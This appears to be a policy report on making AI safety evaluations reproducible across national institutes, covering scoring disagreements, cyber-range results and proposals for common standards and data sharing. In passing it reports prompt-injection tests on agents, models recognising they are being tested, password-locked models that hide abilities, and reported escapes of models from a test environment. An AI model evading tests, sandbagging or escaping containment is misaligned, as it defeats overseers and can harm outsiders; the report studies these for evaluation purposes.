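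Human reviewers were also inconsistent. In South Korea, four reviewers often disagreed, and the same person sometimes changed a verdict on a second reading. Reviewers could also see the AI's verdict while they worked, which may have biased their own verdicts towards it. The Japanese team recommended hiding it, and in the next exercise the organisers kept the AI verdicts on a separate sheet.

Translation sometimes changed the test. An English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for "copy", so the request sounded more innocent. Differences in national law could also change the test. One prompt treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as copyrighted, but its Canadian copyright had ended in 2016, so a model could supply the poem there without infringing copyright.

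Testers should not try to remove every difference of this kind. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the same output can be low-risk in one setting and dangerous in another, depending on local rules, infrastructure and attackers. A Canadian and a British reviewer who disagree about a poem may each be right about their own country's law. Such cases were probably a minority, since Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the models' answers and the rest to the reviewers.

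The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reports that members agreed beforehand on all the prompts for the exercise's cybersecurity strand, which made the review faster than in the pilot. But only the UK ran these tests, so they could not show whether another institute would have got the same scores.

### Agents, fraud and leaked data

The agent exercise of July 2025, which members reported in full in January 2026, was harder to score because reviewers had to judge a whole series of actions. For the strand on fraud and leaks, members prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In 93 tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful, and the agent passed if it refused. In 38, the user made a harmless request, but a file or web page that the agent opened contained a hidden malicious instruction, and the agent had to resist it while still helping the user. The other 25 were harmless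 requests that were vague or easy to handle unsafely, such as posting a list of messages when one contained a password. The agent passed these if it did the job safely or asked for clarification, and failed if it refused.

Model A passed about 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged about 46%. Model B passed about 14% to 35% and averaged about 23%.

A single pass rate counts both refusing a criminal and helping an honest user, so it hides how well a model does each. Seah and colleagues report that the French institute found this rate extremely difficult to interpret. The Canadian reviewers found that hidden instructions were less likely to work in Farsi than in English, and suspected that the models were worse at following them in Farsi. If so, improving the models' Farsi would make them less safe in that language.

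Teams reported different pass rates even for the same set of English results. In their separate chapters on the exercise, the Canadian, Korean and French teams give Model A's English pass rate as 57.1%, 59.5% and 60%. The teams may have differed in how they treated tasks that reviewers could not assess, since leaving such tasks out raises the rate.

Two AI judges also scored the agents and, according to UK AISI, disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. The errors were again larger than these averages in some small groups of tasks, as the Japanese team found when it compared human and AI verdicts on English tasks about leaks. On 25 tasks with hidden instructions, the humans gave one agent a pass rate of 84% and the AI judge gave it 28%. On 25 vague but harmless requests, the humans gave the other agent 28% and the AI judge gave it 72%. Errors in opposite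 directions can cancel out, so an AI judge can produce a believable overall score while getting many individual cases wrong.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. On this evidence, the sample should include every type of task.

### How much 156 tasks can show

Even with perfect judges, a test with few tasks gives an imprecise result. Suppose that a model passes 46% of 156 tasks in one language. If the tasks are a random sample of all similar tasks, the standard error, which measures how much the pass rate would typically vary from one such sample to another, is

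√(0.46 × 0.54 / 156) ≈ 0.040, or 4 percentage points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 8 points, either side of the score, so it runs from 38% to 54%. If the threshold were 50%, the tester could not tell whether the model was above or below it. A second institute with 156 equally good tasks could easily get 51% and reach the opposite verdict without either institute having made a mistake. Halving the interval to 4 points either side would take about 600 tasks.

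The difference between two results is even less certain than either result. If each comes from its own 156 tasks, chance can easily produce a gap of up to about 11 points. Model A's pass rates in English and Farsi, 57.1% and 47.4% by the Canadian count, were less than 10 points apart.

Testers can do better by comparing results task by task. The Korean team matched 239 English results with the Korean results for the same tasks. The agents passed in both languages 62 times, failed in both 118 times, passed only in English 50 times and passed only in Korean 9 times. If language made no difference, each language should account for about 30 of the 59 one-language passes, give or take 8, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for a split of 50 to 9. But the comparison can't show whether the agents behaved worse in Korean or the Korean reviewers were stricter. Confidence intervals don't account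 for differences between reviewers, mistranslated tasks or broken tools.

### Hacking tasks and overlooked settings

In the cybersecurity strand, testers gave two open models, labelled E and F, ten attempts at each task on two public benchmarks, Cybench and the easier InterCode. They then changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected the scores.

Changing the agent's instructions or taking away one of its tools had no significant effect in the members' main statistical analysis, so institutes testing jointly may not have to match every detail. The choice of benchmark mattered most. In one set of runs, Model E solved 67.5% of the InterCode tasks and 10.5% of the Cybench tasks, so a threshold for "hacking ability" means very little unless it specifies the test.

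Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened Model E's results but hardly changed Model F's. (The key findings and UK AISI's summary have this the other way round, but the detailed analysis consistently names Model E.) Seah and colleagues suggest this is because Model F's configuration had two other settings that limited random choices, while Model E's had no effective limit of this kind. Two institutes could therefore agree on a temperature, leave the other settings at different defaults, and get different scores.

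Model E solved almost no additional Cybench tasks when the testers doubled its limit of 2.5 million tokens, even though it had reached that limit on about 81% of its failed attempts. The transcripts showed that it often repeated a plan that had already failed. Model F tended to give up early instead. UK AISI warned that a low limit could still hide the abilities of stronger models, so testers would have to repeat this check for each new generation.

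The number of attempts affects both how precise a score is and what it means. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. But Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its average score on that task is 20%, but its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Two institutes would therefore report very different results for the same model if one used the average and the other used the best of ten.

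Faults in the test environment also distorted the scores. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. In one task, both models failed all ten times, and the testers traced a failed download to the test computer's network. Another task's instructions named a file that did not exist, which caused four failures in ten attempts. Stronger models might have worked around these problems, so it isn't clear whether testers should exclude the affected attempts.

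The decision can matter more than the difference between the models. In the runs mentioned above, Model E solved 67.5% of InterCode and Model F 56.5%. If those percentages of failures were faulty here and testers dropped only those attempts, the scores would rise to about 70% and 68%, and Model E's lead would shrink from 11 points to about two. This overstates the correction, because some successful attempts also ran into faults and should be dropped. Still, two institutes with the same logs could honestly disagree about whether Model E was clearly better.

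### What the exercises cannot show

Only the pilot produced published scores for each country on the same model and the same test. In the agent exercise, the British, European and Australian institutes all ran a common baseline, but the published analysis does not separate their results. The Network's direct evidence on agreement between countries therefore comes from the pilot, which covered three institutes, one model and two easy tests. The conflicting scores from the British and American tests of o1 are useful but weaker evidence, because the two institutes used partly different tasks.

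Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks, except France's internal hacking benchmark and Kenya's fraud tasks. A model may have been trained on public tasks, in which case institutes could agree closely on a score that overstates its ability. The pilot, the language exercise and the cybersecurity strand of the agent exercise used only open-weight models. Any institute can keep an identical copy of such a model. A closed model runs on the developer's servers, and the developer can change the model or its filters between one institute's test and the next.

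None of the exercises tested an unreleased model. In a pre-release test, institutes may have only days, and secrecy may prevent them from exchanging the kind of logs that testers used to solve the GSM8K puzzle. The exercises also did not measure biological or chemical capabilities, where reviewers need specialist knowledge to tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds confident.

### Newer work on reproducing results

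*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) suggests that much of the variation in results is unrelated to which country runs the test. It reports 23 runs of one 95-task test of AI agents, all in the same configuration, with scores ranging from 57.9% to 76.8%. That spread is twice as wide as the one between the three countries on SQuAD2.0. The agent acted differently each time, and the AI judge also wrote new scoring criteria for each run. A government with a threshold of 70% could therefore get a pass on one run and a fail on another from the same laboratory.

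Repeating the test helps a great deal. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), only 79% of individual tests gave the same verdict in all three runs, but average scores were almost perfectly correlated between runs. In pairwise comparisons on tasks that both models could solve alone, the higher-ranked model won in 294 of 300 pairs. Laboratories may therefore find it easier to agree on which model is stronger than on whether a model has reached a fixed level.

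Two countries that used the same AI judge could agree almost perfectly and both be wrong, because repeating an assessment doesn't correct the judge's bias. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares four automatic scoring methods on 2,160 agent runs. An AI judge that assessed the same run twice gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but the judges' errors tended to go in one direction, which depended on the model and its prompt.

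Judges also change over time. *CARE-MH* (2026) reports that, in tests of mental health chatbots, newer GPT and Gemini judges consistently gave the same answers lower scores than older versions did. If Japan updated its judge and France didn't, their scores would diverge even if the tested model stayed the same.

Poor records make such differences hard to trace. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 5,079 results that eight organisations had reported on MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge test, and found that 98% lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes how researchers reran public tests and compared the scores with the official records, which revealed details that the final percentages alone would not have shown. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the individual scores matched. On another test, the official records for one family of models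 contained only empty answers, which had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers and low but positive scores. On a third, the rerun and the official run followed the same procedure but drew different questions, so the scores could not be compared.

### Whether the science is ready for a standard

One view is that evaluation science is still too young for a fixed standard. Tests go out of date quickly. A law built around GSM8K, for example, would now be almost no use to regulators comparing frontier models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a cycle in which new benchmarks are regularly "introduced, improved on, gamed, and saturated".

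Models have also become better at detecting tests. According to the same document, Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier models, often saw Claude 4.6 remark that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was. If institutes adopted one fixed test, developers and models would have more chances to learn to recognise it, and every country would be misled in the same way.

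NIST calls the practices in its draft guide "preliminary", and it used the same word for the consensus that the Network's members reached in San Diego. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) warns that such guidelines could miss important differences if evaluators test only through a developer's programming interface and measure only accuracy. These include differences in how consistently deployed products answer and whether their safeguards hold.

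Supporters of earlier standards answer that waiting has a downside, because companies and governments already base decisions on these tests. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by the OECD's AI observatory, reports an emerging consensus that the shortcomings need to be fixed promptly. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) adds that scientists normally discover distorted measurements by trying to reproduce them. It also argues that the most important claims are now the hardest to check. Outsiders can often reproduce a benchmark score, but they can rarely retrace how a developer concluded that a model was safe enough to release.

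The case for waiting is convincing against one permanent test with one pass mark, but much weaker against common rules for running and reporting tests. Institutes already know they should record the token limit and parsing method, repeat runs, report an uncertainty interval, and check AI judges' scores against human scores. These rules will still be useful when today's benchmarks are obsolete, and by following them the institutes would have found the cause of the GSM8K gap within hours instead of after weeks of meetings.

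These rules would not have closed the gap on SQuAD2.0, where the three institutes recorded scores of 73, 78 and 83 because they had put different amounts of effort into their prompts. To get the same result, their governments would first have to decide whether to measure what the model usually does or the most it can do.

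## How a common standard for security-sensitive scenarios could be built

For dangerous capabilities, governments usually need to know the most a model can do. But two institutes can both try to measure this and still reach different conclusions. A common standard would have to describe the path to harm and the capability claim, and fix the tasks, elicitation budget, test conditions, human baseline and threshold. It would also have to specify what goes into the report and when the rules need review.

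A British test from late 2026 shows how much these details matter. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took control of the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The network, called Zero Energy, imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier tests of this kind, but it did not do so in this one.

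GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that such progress changes the risks for all organisations.

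### The path to harm, the claim and the tasks

A path to harm describes who could hurt whom, and by what means. For Zero Energy, a criminal in one country might pay to use a model that runs in a second and steal research from a company in a third. Testers would then imitate an attacker with a modest budget and no expert help. If a government worries more about a foreign army attacking its power grid, the attacker would have skilled staff who can steer the model. Zero Energy would be a poor test of that danger, because the models worked alone and UK AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker.

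The Network's members disagree about whether every evaluation needs such a risk model. One should be compulsory for security-sensitive scenarios, because without it evaluators can't decide which test network to build or how much the attacker may spend.

The capability claim is the sentence that the test could prove or disprove. For Zero Energy, a careful version would be that, given only a goal, the model can take control of a small, hardened company network without human help, if it starts with some inside access and nobody responds to the attack. "AI can hack companies" leaves out these details, all of which matter to a government deciding what to do.

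Developers' claims are often broader. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal. UK AISI said its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. The results are good evidence that the models can attack a hardened target from a goal alone, but much weaker evidence that they can exploit flaws in many real systems, because Zero Energy is one simulated network.

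The choice of tasks can reverse an assessment's conclusion. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave GPT-6 Astra tasks that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the tasks rated "Hard" and none of those rated "Elite". A government that had set its threshold at solving one "Elite" task would have found the model below it.

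A test can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so a country that relied on this test alone might have considered it fairly harmless. Yet according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model found and exploited serious, previously unknown flaws in several real, widely used systems. A standard should therefore require several kinds of task, such as finding flaws, moving through a network and avoiding detection. It should also specify whether a model has to do well on one of them or all to cross the threshold.

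### The elicitation budget

In the Network's 2025 hacking exercise, testers normally stopped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. If cost rose roughly in line with tokens, even its quickest run, which cost about $50, probably used more than 20 million. An institute testing the same model on the same network with the 2.5 million limit would probably have recorded no successes.

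A time limit could also lead to different ratings for two models that Britain gave the same perfect score. Suppose another country stopped every run after 24 hours and called a model dangerous if it succeeded in at least half its runs. GPT-6.2 Astra would count as dangerous, since at least six of its 12 runs took 15.4 hours or less, but GPT-6 Astra would not, since at least six of its 11 runs took 42.6 hours or more.

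Test results also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American contractor tested the models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. A ranking made without the harness would have given a government very little information about what an attacker could do with one.

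UK AISI describes its result as a lower bound and notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A common standard could require results at several budgets, such as $50, $500 and $5,000 a run. Governments could then use the result for the budget that best matches the attackers they are worried about, and see whether the success rate was still rising at the highest budget.

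### The test conditions

Here are the main conditions behind the British result, with the difference that another choice could make.

| Condition in the British test | Another country's choice | Possible effect on its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards off | Test the version that the public can use | The model refuses much of the work and looks far less dangerous |
| Automated protection, but nobody responding to the attack | Add a team of defenders | The model may succeed less often, or only when it avoids notice |
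| Extra access to internal systems at the start, because of a setup error | Start fully outside the network | Some or all runs may fail before the model gets in |
| Median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra | Stop each run at $100 | At most six of its 12 runs succeed |
| Small network without cloud services or real users | Build a larger, more typical one | It could go either way, with more ways in but more to search |

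Testing with or without safeguards can change which of two models looks safer. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, the company reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A country that tested only the public versions could reasonably call Astra the safer model, but Britain found it far more capable. The British finding matters more if someone steals the weights or finds a reliable way past the safeguards, while the refusal rate matters more for criminals using ordinary accounts. A standard should require both measurements to be reported separately.

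Defenders are harder to standardise because real organisations differ. UK AISI acknowledged that its earlier simulated networks lacked active defenders and defensive software. Zero Energy added the software but still had no security team. A large bank would probably notice an attack that a small hospital with no security staff at night would miss, so these conditions are more realistic for some victims than for others. Institutes could run the test twice, with and without a defending team, and report both rates.

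The setup error is the condition other governments could most easily overlook. The models had no login details, but they could reach internal systems that UK AISI had meant to block off. The institute treats the result as that of an attacker who already had a foothold. In the next version, it plans to test models separately with and without a foothold, which would show both whether a model can break in and what it can do once inside.

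Testers also need to contain the models. UK AISI kept internet access off throughout. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* mentions reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Isolation can make scores slightly too low, since a real attacker's model could look things up online, but that is better than a test that harms outsiders.

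### The human baseline

With a human baseline, a government can judge whether a result is unusual. Some news coverage of Zero Energy compared the model's fastest run, a little over five hours, with the five months people took to build the network. Thesis9 points out that this compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to build it.

UK AISI estimated that human experts would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of The Last Ones, an earlier simulated network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Such an estimate is useful but weaker than a measurement. Another institute could ask different experts, get 10 hours or 40, and disagree with UK AISI about whether the model worked faster than a person.

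A standard could require at least a few experts to attempt the same network with the same starting access. The report would give their experience, their tools and the number who failed. UK AISI urges caution in comparing models and people by time, because AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. Cost may be a more informative comparison. If a skilled human tester charges $100 an hour, $168 buys less than two hours of work.

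### The threshold and its uncertainty

A threshold needs a number and a rule for cases where evidence is limited. For example, if a model succeeds in twelve out of twelve runs, testers can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is at least about 78%. A model with a 78% success rate would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty, because 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05.

Showing that a model is above a threshold can take only a few trials. If the threshold is a 50% success rate, five successes in a row are enough, since a model at exactly 50% would manage this only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

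Clearing a model takes far more runs. A success rate of 10% gives an attacker about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 10%, testers need 29 failures in a row, because 0.9²⁸ is slightly above 0.05. At $429 a run, this would cost about $12,000. A small institute could afford that, but there is a danger that it would stop after five failures and declare the model safe.

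A standard should allow three verdicts: above the threshold, below it, and not yet known. It also has to specify what a developer must do while the verdict is not yet known. Treating the model as above the threshold until testers finish would give the developer a good reason to help them finish quickly.

However, more runs on Zero Energy would reveal little about how AI systems perform on other networks. NIST's guide AI 800-3 proposes statistical models that can separate differences between test questions from differences between AI systems, and illustrates the method with 22 frontier AI models on three benchmarks. The same idea applies to hacking tests, but testers cannot estimate how much networks differ if they have only one. They would need several, and each may take months to build.

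### The report and the date of review

A report should let another government reconstruct the claim without asking the testers what they meant. It must give the exact version of the model, because two countries could otherwise use the same product name for different models. After its first tests of Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI received a newer version that did better and completed both of the institute's simulated networks.

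UK AISI also reported its own setup error, though doing so was probably embarrassing. Without that report, other governments might have concluded that the models had broken in from outside.

A standard meant to inform decisions about release would also need a short early report to governments and a full public one later. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before the model's release. It published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model.

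The rules also need an expiry date. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, under a fixed token limit. Task length would grow about 2.8 times in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second, so a threshold reviewed once a year could be badly out of date for much of that year.

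It would be safer to review tasks, budgets and thresholds every six months, and immediately whenever a model succeeds in every run. Record-keeping rules could stay in place longer.

### What existing texts already fix

Several organisations have written parts of such a standard. These parts differ in whether they are binding, which risks they cover and how precisely they describe tests.

| Text | Legal force | Coverage | Precision | Status |
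|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary | Automated benchmark tests of language models and agents | Detailed on procedure, without danger thresholds | Draft published January 2026; comments closed on 31 March |
| Safety chapter of the EU code | Voluntary to sign, but a way to show compliance with binding law | Severe risks from the most advanced general-purpose models | Rules for sound tests; developers define their own risk levels | Published July 2025; EU powers to fine scheduled from August 2026 |
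| ISO/IEC standards | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them | AI management, laboratory competence and AI testing in general | Detailed on organisation, general on dangerous capabilities | Management standard from 2023; testing series still growing in 2025 |
| CEN-CENELEC standards | Voluntary, with legal benefits once the EU formally cites them | Mainly high-risk uses, such as software for hiring | Meant to turn legal duties into technical requirements | Behind schedule; in 2025 the target was the end of 2026 |
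| OpenAI's "Critical" level | The company's own commitment | OpenAI's models | Describes an ability, without a task, budget or success rate | Applied to the GPT-6.2 models in November 2026 |

The EU code has the strongest legal backing. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and a developer can follow the code to show that it has done so. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that an appendix to the safety chapter requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A European regulator could fairly question the external validity of Zero Energy, meaning whether its results hold outside the test, because it has no cloud services and most organisations use them. But the code lets developers define their own levels of risk, so two companies could treat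 the same hacking ability differently.

NIST's draft is more useful for the daily work of testing. It leaves the limits to governments and developers and covers only automated benchmarks, though NIST expects CAISI to write further voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. In July 2026 the Network's guidance still cited the NIST document as a draft. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, responded with findings on the reliability of AI agents. Reliability matters a great deal for hacking, where one success in ten tries may be enough.

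ISO and the IEC are worldwide standards bodies, and CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts. Their most useful contribution here may be ISO/IEC 17025, an older standard that sets out requirements for staff, equipment, records and quality control at any testing laboratory. A government could require an AI institute to meet it before there is agreement on a threshold for hacking capability.

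A common standard could take its legal duty from the EU code, much of its procedure from the NIST draft, and its laboratory rules from ISO/IEC 17025. None of these texts provides a shared set of dangerous tasks or a level at which every developer has to act.

### How chemical weapons inspectors choose laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, has dealt with a similar problem of trust. It sometimes sends samples from inspections to national laboratories, and an accusation against a government may depend on what they find. The OPCW therefore relies only on laboratories that have already identified unknown samples correctly.

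The OPCW normally holds proficiency tests twice a year. One laboratory prepares samples of materials such as soil or water and adds chemicals related to the treaty. Participants aren't told which chemicals to expect, and have 15 days to identify them and submit a report with supporting measurements. Another laboratory helps the OPCW evaluate the reports. Participants get a lower grade if they miss a chemical and fail if they report one that isn't there.

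To join the list for environmental samples, a laboratory needs an accredited quality system and at least two As and a B in three consecutive tests. It then has to keep taking tests, and the OPCW can suspend it if its grades slip.

At least two of the listed laboratories analyse each real sample, so even one with perfect grades doesn't decide a case alone. The OPCW can also add control samples whose contents it knows. After the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England, the Russian foreign minister pointed to traces of a different agent in a Swiss laboratory's findings. The OPCW replied that the substance came from a control sample it had prepared. The check had worked as intended, but it also gave a government a way to cast doubt on the result.

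### A proficiency test for AI testers

AI institutes could take a similar test, each using an identical copy of an open-weight reference model. The organisers need to know the right answer, as the OPCW does because it prepares the soil samples itself. This is difficult with a frontier model because nobody knows everything it can do.

The organisers could get round this by deliberately hiding an ability in a model. In 2024 Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained "password-locked" models, which performed well when the prompt contained a password and imitated a weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. For a proficiency test, the ability could be harmless, such as skill in an invented programming language.

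Each institute would receive two models, one with the hidden skill and one without it, and would not be told which is which. An institute that finds nothing in the model with the skill has missed something a determined attacker might find, while reporting the skill in the other model is a false alarm. The organisers could also send logs with planted faults, such as a failed download or a model that looked up the answers, and ask the institutes to find them.

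For numerical scores, laboratories in other fields often calculate

*z* = (*x* − *X*) / *σ*,

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the reference value and *σ* is the spread that the organisers consider acceptable. A *z* between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one beyond 3 in either direction is not. Suppose the Network had set *X* at 96% and *σ* at 1 point for the arithmetic test in its pilot. Singapore's first score of 89.9% would have given −6.1, a clear failure. Its corrected score of 96.2% would have given 0.2, and the British score of 94.8% would have given −1.2, so both would have passed.

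Such a test would be a good way for states outside the Network to begin taking part. Brazil, for example, could take it without seeing an unreleased model or a secret task, and members would find repeated good grades hard to dismiss.

However, a pass would prove less than it does in chemistry. A laboratory that could identify a nerve agent last year probably still can, because the molecule hasn't changed. A new AI model may respond to methods that nobody used last year, so each pass should expire after about a year. Each pass should also apply to only one field, because an institute that is good at recovering a programming language may be poor at judging a dangerous answer in biology.

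### Accepting another country's results

Once governments have evidence that foreign testers are competent, they could move to mutual recognition. How much sovereignty they give up depends on what they agree to accept. Japan could accept British data showing, for instance, that GPT-6.2 Astra took over a certain kind of network in 12 of 12 runs, and then apply its own threshold. It would give up much more by accepting Britain's verdict that a model is safe enough to release.

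Chemical safety offers a precedent for countries accepting each other's test data. Under an OECD system that dates from 1981, participating countries accept a chemical safety test done in any one of them if the laboratory followed the agreed methods and quality rules, but each government still decides whether to allow the chemical. Brazil, India and South Africa take part although they are not OECD members, so a system designed by a fairly small group can admit others later.

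Starting with data also makes sense for frontier AI. A Japanese institute that read the British report could see that the models had started with inside access, and run only the missing test, in which they start from outside. The developer would face fewer repeated tests, and fewer people would need access to an unreleased model, which should appeal to American officials who worry about leaks. But a country can recognize another's test results only if it can read the report, and a classified American test would not provide one it could read.

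### Stale tasks and weak rules

Tasks lose their value quickly. UK AISI expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time the institute used it. Tasks can also leak into training data, so the Network advises evaluators to consider keeping questions or answers private. NIST's new evaluation programme similarly uses data that models have not seen, although PYMNTS reports that it will begin with models that process images as well as text.

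States can reduce both problems by standardising the procedure and letting each institute write its own tasks. If the Japanese tasks leaked, the British ones would still be usable, and a developer would find it harder to train a model for every country's test. The drawback is that scores from different countries might not be comparable.

A shared reference model would also help here. Suppose it solves 40% of the British tasks and 25% of the Japanese ones, which are harder, and a new model solves 60% and 45%. With a fixed threshold of 50%, the two countries would reach opposite verdicts. If the threshold is instead twice the reference model's odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of tasks solved, both countries find that the new model has crossed it. The odds rise from 0.67 to 1.5 in Britain, a factor of 2.25, and from 0.33 to 0.82 in Japan, a factor of about 2.5.

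This only works if the two sets of tasks measure similar abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with real software flaws but failed on Zero Energy, which shows how much results can differ between two hacking tests. Governments would also have to decide how dangerous the reference model is, because no ratio can measure that.

If every state has to agree, the common standard could be only as strict as the most reluctant state will accept. The Common Criteria arrangement, under which more than 30 countries recognise each other's security certificates for computer products, is some evidence for this. Its members used to recognise certificates up to the fourth of seven levels of scrutiny. Since a revision in 2014, they have generally recognised only the first two, unless a product follows a jointly agreed profile. But a group of European countries went on recognising higher levels among themselves,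 so the low common level did not prevent stricter cooperation.

An AI standard could work the same way, with a minimum for everyone and stricter rules for states that want them. The main risk is that developers treat the minimum as sufficient. A large market such as the EU could prevent this by requiring developers to pass the stricter test before selling there.

Governments seem less likely to accept weak compromises on procedure than on thresholds, since few would openly argue for leaving the model version out of a report. The elicitation budget is an exception. A government that wants its own companies' models to look safe has a reason to prefer a small budget, and a budget of 2.5 million tokens would have made GPT-6.2 Astra look harmless. This is a strong reason to insist on results at several budgets, even if states agree on little else.

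Separate tasks also require more trust. Britain would have to rely on a Japanese score from tasks it had never seen, and Japan might have good reasons not to share them.

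## What states can share without giving away sensitive capabilities

A government may have good reasons to keep its test tasks from an ally. A hacking task can contain a working attack, and a task modelled on a real power station shows where that station is weak. How much two states can share depends on what each is trying to protect, and from whom.

### What a security test can reveal

The tasks reveal which attacks the testers consider plausible and, at worst, how to carry them out. A set of questions and answers about making a weapon could serve as a partial manual. Nearly every government, including those that will never run such a test, wants to keep this information from attackers.

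The scores reveal the model's abilities. A thief can use them to decide which model is worth stealing, and a rival laboratory can learn from them that a certain feat is possible. A government may also want to keep an ability to itself. The NSA (2026) describes its work as covering both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity, so it could use a model that finds security flaws both to spy and to defend. For the developer, a high score can attract customers but also restrictions.

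The United States has become more secretive about publishing scores. Miller (2026), in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, reports that in June 2026 National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models. The results now go to internal government channels, according to Catenaa's *White House restricts public AI safety reports amid security concerns*. CAISI still published its assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI a month later, so the order seems to allow reports on Chinese models, whose abilities the US government has less reason to hide.

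A test can also reveal secrets about the state that runs it. Suppose an intelligence service has watched a foreign group break into a port, and testers turn the group's method into a task. If the task leaks, the group learns that someone was watching. Or suppose a test uses a simulated copy of a real ministry's network. A high score then suggests that the ministry is vulnerable. Intelligence services want to keep both kinds of information even from close allies.

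Testers may learn the developer's trade secrets, such as how it trained the model, how its safeguards work and when it plans to launch. Competitors and foreign spies would like to have this information. *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, published by Compare the Cloud, quotes Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI, a British defence think tank, who warned that the risks of giving outsiders access to advanced models "remain poorly mapped and inadequately standardised". Hurel's examples include leaked intellectual property, compromised models and exploitation by state-sponsored attackers.

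A transcript of a single test run can contain all of these secrets. In the Network's pilot, the testers had to read transcripts together to find out why their arithmetic scores differed. Transcripts of a hacking test would be the most useful records for helping two institutes agree, but they are also the most dangerous to exchange.

### From methods alone to a joint test

States can share only their testing methods, share only a verdict, run a partner's test themselves and share the results, give a partner remote access to the model, or conduct a joint classified test. Each option generally reveals more than the one before, although a detailed method can reveal more about a threat than a verdict alone.

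If the home government shares only its methods, the partner learns how to build and run a similar test, which it can use on any model it can access. But it learns nothing about unreleased models, and has to trust that the home government ran the test properly and would warn it about a serious result. The methods may also be too vague to reproduce the test, or so detailed that they help attackers. The Network's published guidance is an example of this kind of sharing.

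With a verdict, the partner learns only whether a model is above or below a threshold. It must trust the tasks, the testers' effort, the choice of threshold and the honesty of the report, and it can't see how close the result was. ISED, the Canadian industry department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for which the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. If the threshold were 80%, the partner would hear "above" without learning that the true score could plausibly be below 80%. Verdicts can also reveal more than the home government intended. If the partner may choose a new threshold each time it asks, seven yes-or-no answers are enough to find a secret score to the nearest percentage point, because they can distinguish 2⁷ = 128 values.

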